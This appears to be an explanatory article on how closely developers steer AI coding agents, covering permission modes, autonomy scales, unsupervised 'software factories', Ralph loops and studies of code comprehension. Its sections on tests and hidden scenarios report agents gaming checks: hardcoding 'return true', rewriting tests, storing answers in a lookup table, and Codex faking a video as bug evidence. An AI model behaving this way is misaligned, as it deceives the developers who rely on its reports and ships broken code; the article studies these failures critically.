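# How much human steering AI coding agents need

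## What coding agents do and how people steer them

An AI coding agent is a program that does software work on its own for a while. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits code, and runs commands and tests until its AI model treats the task as finished. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Steering is anything a person does to direct that work, whether before the agent starts, while it works or after it stops. Developers disagree about how much steering agents need, partly because they use the word for different activities.

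### One bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop prints invoice dates in American order, so a customer in Berlin reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March. A developer starts an agent in the project's folder and types, "Invoice dates are in the wrong order for German customers, please fix."

The model receives much more than that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness, the program around the model in OpenAI's agent, first assembles a longer text. This text contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing guidance from the developer, and the current folder, followed by the prompt. Standing guidance usually sits in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads in every session. The developer can therefore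 steer the agent before it does anything. For example, a line in that file about how the project handles dates might settle a question that the prompt leaves open.

The model then either writes a closing message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a search for every piece of code that formats a date. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model, which again either closes or requests another tool call. This cycle is called the agent loop. The model never accesses the disk directly. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides from autumn 2026, points out that nothing changes until the harness runs the tool, so a permission check can take place before it does.

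In the example, the search turns up one shared function that formats dates for invoices, emails and a spreadsheet that the accounts department imports every month. The agent could fix the bug in at least two ways, by changing the shared function or by changing only the invoice page. It can stop here and propose a plan for the developer to accept or reject, a step called plan approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent explores and writes a proposal but normally cannot edit the source code until the developer agrees. The developer can also send the plan back with comments, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it.

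Once the agent starts editing, the harness may show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action, before the agent changes a file or runs a command. How often this happens depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most such actions. A looser mode allows file edits and a few routine file commands without a prompt but requires approval for the rest. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the developer and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

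The agent runs the tests, and one fails because it still checks for the American order. The error message goes back to the model, which calls for another edit and test run. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. The developer can interrupt at any of them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the agent at once, while a typed correction, such as "Leave the spreadsheet alone", waits for the current tool calls to finish and reaches the model before its next step.

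Each pass through the loop adds text to the conversation, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in the instruction file.

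Eventually the model writes a message saying that dates now follow the customer's country, and calls no more tools. This ends the run, the stretch of work between one human instruction and the next (Bolin calls it a turn). Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls this everyday pattern a manual loop because a person has to start each run with a prompt. The agent may then open a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase, and a colleague may do a code review, reading the finished change and deciding whether to accept it.

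Suppose the agent changes the shared function. The tests pass and the German invoices look right. But the accounts spreadsheet, which no test covers, now has the day first in some rows and the month first in others, so next month's import will misread it. This is a deviation, meaning a difference between what the agent did and what the person wanted, whether or not the code works. A specification, which is a written statement of what the software must do and the limits it must stay within, could have ruled it out if the person writing it had remembered the spreadsheet.

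The developer can still undo the edits because Claude Code copies each file before changing it. Anthropic calls these copies checkpoints. They can't undo changes the agent has made to a remote database. The UT Austin slides use "checkpoint" more generally, for a point at which work stops until a person or program has checked it.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight that developers can use during a task. It is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the three researchers.

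*A priori control* means directing and limiting the agent before handing over a task, for example with an instruction file, permission settings or a ban on certain code libraries. One interviewee kept a list of things the agent must never delete. In *co-planning*, the developer and agent agree on a goal before execution starts. This includes drafting a plan and splitting a large task into small ones, and sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines by hand and lets the agent build on them. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's log or written reasoning while it works, and pausing or stopping it if something looks wrong. The interviewees did little of this. *Post hoc review* takes place after the run and includes reading the changed code, testing it and sending the agent back to repair it.

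The boundaries between these forms are somewhat blurry. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the first two were really one, and kept them apart because setting limits in advance differs from guiding a particular task. They also asked their interviewees directly about the time before, during and after execution, so it is not surprising that the answers fall into that order, and they describe the scheme as an organising device. The scheme is still useful because people often discuss oversight as if it begins once there is code to read. In the date example, the easiest time to protect the spreadsheet was before the first edit.

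### From micro-management to unsupervised operation

The four forms describe when a person steps in, but not how much of the job stays with that person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its makers design it to operate without the user's involvement, and they name each of the five levels after the user's remaining role. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are another example. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with a request for an economics report, but the date bug can illustrate them equally well.

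| Level | The user's role | How the date bug gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer tracks down the shared function and decides on the fix. The agent suggests code, or makes an edit when told to. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Developer and agent draft the plan together and divide the work. The developer can edit the agent's code or take over at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the developer how far the new date order should reach. The developer answers and requests changes, but may have no way to take over. |
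| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a fix by itself. It contacts the developer only if it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The developer can read the log and switch the agent off. |

Micro-management is at the top of this table. jedi.be's *AI Manager Styles*, a blog post that sorts developers by how they manage their agents, describes a "micro manager" who watches the terminal scroll and approves every tool call. The "night shift" is near the other end. The developer hands over a detailed plan in the evening and learns in the morning whether it worked. Even this is not level 5 as Feng and colleagues define it, because a level 5 observer can only switch the agent off, while agents like Claude Code also let the user interrupt. In everyday software work, "unsupervised" usually means that nobody is watching the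 agent, although somebody could.

The role names can mislead. On this scale, the agent seldom interrupts an approver, so a developer who clicks "yes" on every command is much closer to an operator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also includes another scale, which uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI instead of the user. A consultant on that scale is an AI that waits until a human calls on it, while a consultant on this one is a user whose agent runs the job.

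Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that most debates about autonomy mix up two questions: how far a single agent may go alone, and how well a person can coordinate many agents. The stages in the jedi.be post combine the two. The final stage, after the night shift, is an "on-call manager" with several agents that call for help when stuck. On the Feng scale, this manager is an approver, a role that gives agents one level less autonomy than an observer does.

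The Feng paper's most important claim for the dispute is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be told to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job. If that is right, how closely people should direct agents does not depend only on how good the models are. It also depends on the kind of work. The paper describes level 1 as well suited to high-stakes jobs that demand expertise, and level 4 as ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions.

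### Actions, approach and result

A single position on a scale also can't show that a developer is strict about one kind of decision and relaxed about another. Developers decide whether a command is safe to run (approving an action), whether a change is the right one to make (directing the approach), and whether the finished change did what it was supposed to do (accepting the result). People in the debate often treat these three decisions as one.

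In the date example, every command was harmless, so a developer who inspected each one would have had no reason to refuse any of them. The plan also sounded sensible, and only someone thinking of the accounts spreadsheet would have objected to it. Anyone else would have had to check the result to find the fault.

The UT Austin slides state that "Approving the plan is not approving the result." They describe two checkpoints, one before the edits and one before acceptance. People skim the plan at the first because it reads confidently, then accept the change at the second because they liked the plan. The slides recommend naming the evidence that will decide acceptance before any edits are made. Here that might be a German invoice, an American one and a trial import of the spreadsheet.

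In Claude Code, approving a plan is separate from approving the actions that carry it out. When a plan is ready, the developer can approve it and let auto mode handle the edits, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. Developers who give up permission prompts can still decide whether to accept the finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and whose engineers then review the finished pull requests.

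Approving an agent's actions and directing its approach are not fully separate in practice. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, so a developer who turns it on only to avoid permission prompts loses some chances to direct the approach.

### How the question arose

Language models that could write software drew wide attention from 2021, but while they only completed lines of code, developers accepted or ignored each suggestion on the spot and had no run to oversee. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not count autocomplete as an agent. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what you want, accepting what comes back and hardly looking at the code. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. Runs were still short in mid-2025, when the interviewed developers mostly gave agents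 jobs on production software that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, though one let prototype work go on for 20 minutes or more. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the tool still asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and leave it running with those settings. By August the company was making auto mode the default and recommending it for leaving agents at work for hours.

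The models had also changed. The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), records METR's August 2025 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, both at 50%. The error range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has few tasks that long. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit, though the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. An evaluation METR (2026) published in November rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial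 step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Agents can now finish very long jobs but can still miss what the person wanted, and developers draw different conclusions from this. Some think steering wastes time, because an agent with a clear goal and good tests finishes faster alone. Others think developers have a duty to control agents closely, because they are responsible for the code they ship and cannot take responsibility for code they have not followed.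 Osmani and others think steering is worthwhile only at certain points, which a developer should choose by asking how risky the work is, how easily the team could undo it and what evidence would show that it is right.

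## The case for letting agents run unsupervised

People who think steering wastes time rarely claim that agents get everything right. Their claim is that someone who sits correcting an agent is doing work a machine could do. The argument has four premises:

1. Human attention is the scarce resource. Agents work at night and in parallel, and one person can start more of them than anyone can follow.
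2. Retries are cheap. A failed attempt costs computing time, while preventing the failure costs a developer's time.
3. Models keep improving, so skill at managing today's mistakes soon loses its value.
4. Automatic checks can separate good results from bad ones without anyone reading the code.

If all four hold, developers should put their effort into the goal and the checks, and stay out of the run.

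In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu guesses that one data analysis would have taken him two days without agents, or one to three hours of his attention if he had steered an agent through it. Instead, he let an agent loop on an answer he expected to be wrong and corrected it now and then, which took about five minutes of his time over a few days. Every part he looked at was wrong until he corrected it, but the work "still moved a lot faster than if I tried to steer the LLM". This is one person's guess about one job, and his corrections were still some steering, but by his estimate he spent far less time on it.

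Luu also illustrates why retries can be enough. A model that solved an open mathematics problem once in a hundred tries would be wonderful even if it wrote gibberish the other 99 times, though a code reviewer with the same success rate would be useless. He also used to find agents breaking the rules in his instruction file a few times a day. After he added a line telling them to reread the file once the harness had summarised the conversation, the breaches fell to one every week or two. As models have improved, the line no longer seems necessary, and he isn't sure it ever did anything.

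Luu's case for automatic checks draws on his ten years at Centaur, a small chip designer. Its engineers didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, and most of them generated new random tests, a method known as fuzzing. By his account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, which is why he is "very comfortable shipping code without human review". This is good evidence that a product can be reliable without routine code review. But people designed those chips, and Centaur had as many test engineers as designers. Luu estimates that 55% of the company's effort went into testing.

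The argument depends most on these checks. Retries help only if the good attempt can be identified, and a developer who saves attention by not reading the code has no other way to judge it.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a company selling software that controls which employees can reach which systems, put all four premises into practice. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two rules, that people may not write code and may not review it. McCarthy, then the company's technology chief, started the project with two colleagues in July 2025. He traces the project to a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model in October 2024. Before that, he writes, errors piled up over a long job until the software collapsed. Afterwards, long jobs began to "compound correctness rather than error".

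The team made little progress under its ban on handwritten code until it added tests, and then the agents started taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which makes a function answer yes for every input. If a function is supposed to check whether someone may open a file, and the only test uses someone who has permission, `return true` passes. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

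The team responded by writing scenarios, which are end-to-end stories about what a user wants to do. The team often kept them outside the codebase, much as AI researchers hold back part of their data to test whether a model has learned or only memorised. A language model judged the outcomes, and the team then calculated "satisfaction", the fraction of observed attempts across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

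Suppose the agents attempt 100 scenarios ten times each and the judging model approves 990 of the 1,000 attempts, so satisfaction is 99%. The ten failures might be scattered across the scenarios, or they might all come from one, such as a sacked employee trying to log in. The percentage is the same in both cases, so for security software somebody still has to look at which scenarios failed.

Testing at this volume against real services would run into usage limits and abuse detection, so the team had agents build working copies of six services, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes how the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write the copy. The copy also had to work with the popular public code libraries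 that other programs use to connect to the real service, so the agents had to meet a standard they hadn't written themselves.

McCarthy's benchmark is for each engineer to spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison, who admired the team's work when he visited in October 2025, calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month and finds the method "far less interesting" at that price. Retries are cheap compared with a developer's time, but the cost adds up when agents make thousands of them an hour.

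People still did a good deal of steering, but the factory moved it to before the run. StrongDM says humans define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Its *Factory* page adds "systems-level correction", which seems to mean repairing the process instead of the individual change. The team also published a coding agent called Attractor as three documents with no code, and Willison describes the specification in them as meticulous.

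Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that existing regulation isn't prepared for software made this way. McCarthy's account also includes no defect rates or satisfaction scores, and later events haven't filled that gap. The security company Delinea finished buying StrongDM in March 2026, but it wanted the access-control product, so the sale tells us little about whether the factory worked. As of May, the latest entry in StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a public log of the models the factory used, was from 12 March. In November Delinea's page on StrongDM covered access control and didn't mention the factory. Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico have announced a product that uses hardware keys to prove that a person authorised an agent's action. McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings",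 according to his speaker profile on Sched.

### Looping until the checks pass

A much simpler method needs no copied services and no judging model. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described it in mid-2025 and named it Ralph, after the cheerful, hapless Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. *Ralph Wiggum Loop* gives it as one line of shell script:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

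Ralph is a loop that sends a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the run to end, and sends the same file again, indefinitely. Normally the work stops when the model treats the task as finished, which may be too early, but Ralph starts another run. Each run begins with an empty context window, so the agent doesn't depend on a summary of a long conversation. It checks progress by reading the project's files and the record of past changes.

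The bare script has no way to stop. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* explains that, in practice, developers add a check, such as a test suite, and run the loop until the check passes. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* recommends splitting a project into many small tasks for the loop to take one at a time. Anthropic turned the method into an official Claude Code plugin in late 2025.

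Huntley admits that the first results are poor. *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), a set of notes on his original post, quotes him calling the technique "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world". Because it tends to fail in the same ways, the person can spot the pattern and rewrite the instructions. The person is still steering, but by editing the prompt file rather than intervening in a particular run. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* summarises his wider view that software development is "effectively dead" as a profession while software engineering matters more than ever.

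Before hearing of Ralph, Luu came up with nearly the same method, queuing many copies of a prompt that told the agent to implement a feature if it wasn't done yet. He checked a few times a day and usually found something slightly wrong. His later, more elaborate loops still produce useful work if he leaves them alone for a week, but much less than if he checks daily.

### Three long runs

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the most impressive long run so far. Dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days in August 2026 translating the theorem's proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They wrote 13 million lines of code and generated about six billion output tokens.

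According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for the project beyond a one-line statement of the goal. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the work with occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. The most consequential human decision was probably to move the project to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng and his collaborators that keeps a shared map of what remains to be proved. In early attempts the agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together properly, but the run succeeded after the move.

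In November a team at the company repeated the work without researchers steering the agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first run and produced a proof one-seventh as long. They had only general tools and a shared database, not Prove2Me. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The team also appointed one agent as leader and the other 999 as helpers. Nobody had to steer the agents this time partly because the first run had already settled much of the plan.

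Few software projects have a goal as easy to check as a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and in the first run a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. The agents also had a published proof to follow. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job by hand, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The work also divides neatly into statements that agents can prove separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate well when they exchange defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to treat each other as long-term colleagues.

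Even a proof checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up text. The operation's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results, and from that contradiction one can "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug lay outside the kernel, the core that verifies proofs. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out this exploit, and two independent checkers also accepted it. They checked only correctness, though, and Anthropic notes that the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, would accept.

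Luu's program for playing the board game Azul is closer to ordinary software. He knew nothing about game-playing AI, but with agents based on GPT-5.1 and 5.2 he had a superhuman player after about five hours of his own time. After about 20 hours, it was much stronger than any other he knew of. The obvious measures of progress misled the agents, even though winning a board game sounds as checkable as a proof. A version could gain 1,000 or 2,000 rating points against its predecessors without getting any better against people. Left alone, the agents kept proposing approaches that couldn't work. When Luu tried again with Claude Fable, it needed 15 to 20 corrections before it could continue by itself.

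### Code that passes the tests and fails at the job

A test covers only the cases its author chose, so an agent that revises its code until the tests pass may produce code that works only for those cases. A passing check in a Ralph loop can therefore be misleading, although DreamHost describes the check as "something that can't lie".

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better agents' programs do on tests the agents can see than on hidden tests of the same specification. The researchers gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features in ways the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting, grouping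 and joining tables separately, while a hidden test would do all three in one query. The score is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, so a program that meets the specification should score zero.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they did worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden test scores under all three ways of organising the retries, one of which was a Ralph-style loop. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Extra rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's models should do better, but even the strongest model tested had one.

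The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the retries kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, so retrying made the result worse.

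Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test results as "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. This definition is too broad because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may simply be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database with this flaw passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

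*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that download a project's published fix and copy it, and others that shape their code around the visible tests. One agent repairing a date library identified which settings the tests used and wrote its logic around them. Code that passes its tests can also still be hard to maintain. Orlanski tested two models from early 2026 and found that Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added needless layers of abstraction.

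### Whether hidden scenarios solve the problem

StrongDM replies that agents can't tailor their code to scenarios they never see. The lookup table's score of zero shows that hiding the tests works very well against memorisation. But SpecBench used its hidden tests only to grade the code, whereas StrongDM's agents revise their code until the scenarios succeed. Some information about the failures therefore has to reach the agents, and the scenarios become a little less hidden with each round.

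Zhao and colleagues also tried giving agents visible tests that combined features, as the hidden ones did. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests helped when a capable agent had lacked the right feedback, but they can't give an agent an ability it doesn't have.

Using a second agent as the checker has limits too, particularly if it shares the first one's blind spots. In an earlier version of their study, Zhao and colleagues had models review their own work for signs of gaming each time the score improved. The share of gamed results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another. Luu gets better results by asking several agents with different assigned personalities, including "contrarians", and by making them run the code instead of reasoning about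 it. He learned to be careful with the evidence they produce after he asked Codex in 2025 to prove that it had found the source of a bug. It made a convincing video of the program working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu discovered only by trying it himself that the video showed an artificial setup built to fake the result.

A requirement that nobody thought of is even harder to catch, because the hidden scenarios will omit it too. Zhao and colleagues ran their C tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. That 14.5-point gap was smaller than the unsupervised agents' median of 55, but the compiler was a far bigger project and the comparison wasn't controlled. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that stores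 the word "hello" as a number. It did so because the suite of over 900 programs used in its development contained only valid ones. The human supervision hadn't caught this either, so advocates of unsupervised runs can fairly argue that the remedy was a better test suite, not closer supervision.

Somebody still has to know what the better test suite should contain. Luu is confident in testing, but he finds that agents write poor tests by default and leave strange gaps even in their fuzzers. He hasn't managed to build a loop that keeps improving software without outside information, either from a person or from the product in use. One of his systems turns customers' support tickets into proposed fixes and tries to add a test for each bug, though a person at his company still reviews the fixes. In the invoice date example, a hidden scenario would have protected the spreadsheet only if whoever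 wrote the scenario had remembered the monthly import. Otherwise, the feedback would come when somebody in the accounts department noticed the wrong dates.

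## The case for close human control

When the invoice fix scrambles the accounts spreadsheet, the developer has three problems. The code is worse than it was, the developer may have no idea why, and the accounts department wants to know who let it through. Each problem leads to a separate argument for close control, though people who think such control is a duty tend to combine them. The first argument is about quality, and it weakens as agents' code improves. The second is about understanding, and it would apply even to flawless code if someone had to change it later. The third is about accountability, meaning who has to answer for a failure, whatever caused it.

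Supporters of close control mostly want a person to direct the design, read changes before they ship and keep the amount of code small enough to make both possible. Few of them want a person to approve every command.

### Errors without a bottleneck

Mario Zechner created Pi, the agent framework behind the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Willison (2026) thinks this gives his opinion considerable credibility. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) notes that people and agents both make small errors, such as a useless method or a duplicated block of code. Each one is harmless by itself. People eventually stop repeating a mistake, because someone shouts at them or because they are learning the trade. They also can't type 20,000 lines in a few hours, which limits how many errors can enter a codebase in a day, and when the mess gets painful enough, somebody cleans it up.

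Agents aren't limited to the speed at which people write code, and by default they don't learn from their mistakes. Zechner grants that adding a line to the instruction file can work for a particular kind of error, but a developer can do this only after somebody has noticed the agent making it. If nobody checks the agent's work, its errors go unnoticed until it is too late.

The case for close control can hold even if agents make fewer mistakes per line than people, because agents can write far more code. Suppose a developer writes 200 lines a day with one small flaw in every 100, and a group of agents writes 20,000 lines a day with one flaw in every 1,000. The agents' code has a tenth as many flaws per line, but they add 20 flaws a day while the developer adds two.

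Zechner also thinks the damage is hard to undo. Before an agent changes anything, it searches the codebase for code to edit or reuse, and the bigger the codebase, the more the search misses. An agent that misses an existing date function writes a second one, which makes the codebase bigger. The team discovers the damage when a new feature won't fit or a release deletes users' data. By then it can't trust the tests either, because agents wrote those too. Zechner says large companies with human programmers take years to reach the same state, but two people with agents can reach it in weeks.

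He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. It consists of outages, buggy products and stories of companies that have "agentically coded themselves into a corner", and whether small errors compound still needs to be measured. The weakest step in his argument is probably the claim that agents don't learn. A mistake can be turned into a lint rule, an automatic check on how code is written, which then applies to every agent, whereas what a programmer has learned can be lost when that person leaves. Boris Cherny of Anthropic accepts the danger but prefers this kind of remedy. In a September remark that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than human code. To achieve this, he recommends lint rules, tests, daily fuzzing, and automated reviews and refactoring, and warns that without them "you can end up with a mess".

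Zechner's advice is milder than his title. He is happy to delegate a task if the agent can do it without understanding the whole system, if it can check its own work, or if nobody's life or revenue depends on the result, as long as a person makes the final judgement on quality. He would write the architecture and main interfaces by hand, because the friction of writing them helps a developer work out what the system should be. He would also limit the code agents generate each day to what the developer can review.

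### What experienced developers did in 2025

Many professionals were already working roughly like this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced developers between August and October 2025. The researchers watched 13 developers, with 3 to 25 years in the profession, use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose themselves, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others, who averaged 12.8 years of experience.

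Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code, but they monitored its decisions and tested the program. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

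In the survey, about half the respondents mentioned driving the requirements and design themselves, and on average they reported having to change the agent's code about half the time. Huang and colleagues also counted how many described each kind of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
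| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or work needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human judgement | 0 | 12 |

The researchers recruited the survey group from people who had shown an interest in AI projects on GitHub, and its members rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6. Their enthusiasm makes their insistence on control stronger evidence of what experienced people want. The study didn't measure whether that control made their software better. The agents were also running 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Huang and colleagues expect better tools to reduce the need for line-by-line review, but think production software will still need supervision.

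Developers' familiarity with the work complicates the case for control. All nine who reviewed everything were working in areas they knew well, where they could most easily have done without the agent. The three who let the agent lead were working in unfamiliar areas, where a mistake would have been hardest to spot.

### Code that its owners don't understand

The second argument is that people who stop writing code lose the understanding they need to review it. Researchers use the terms cognitive debt and comprehension debt for the gap between what a person or team understands about a system and what they need to understand to work on it.

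*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well people learn with AI help. Fifty-two developers did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the group without, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

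Shen and Tamkin think the people who coded by hand learned more partly because they hit more errors and had to fix them. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. Two who had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the answer, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to work, stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

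Learning a library is also different from understanding one's own program. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested that understanding with 54 computer science students, who each built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of five lines or fewer, so the students had to put the program together themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a particular piece was for.

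The researchers then took the agent away and had both groups extend their games, for example by adding a reset button. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they were building on better code. They did worse only when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. So understanding the code less did hurt the agent users, but in a program this small the agent's better work made up for it.

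Reviewing edits didn't fully restore the comprehension that agent users had lost. Seven of them accepted changes file by file and averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for six who let edits through automatically. But the reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the task, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand an agent's code by approving its edits.

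Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured the lost understanding in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers planted errors in both, and in a third method the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their handwritten code, 80% in the code they had produced with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming and added about half a minute to the search for errors, so participants saved time overall but missed more errors.

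Each task was a single method, though, and three participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs. Ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". However, Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people in which Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

Bergh (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, reports that students using ChatGPT scored 89% on coding tasks, against 69% for those without it, but only 41% against 53% on recall immediately afterwards. The two groups forgot at about the same rate over the next 48 hours, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with.

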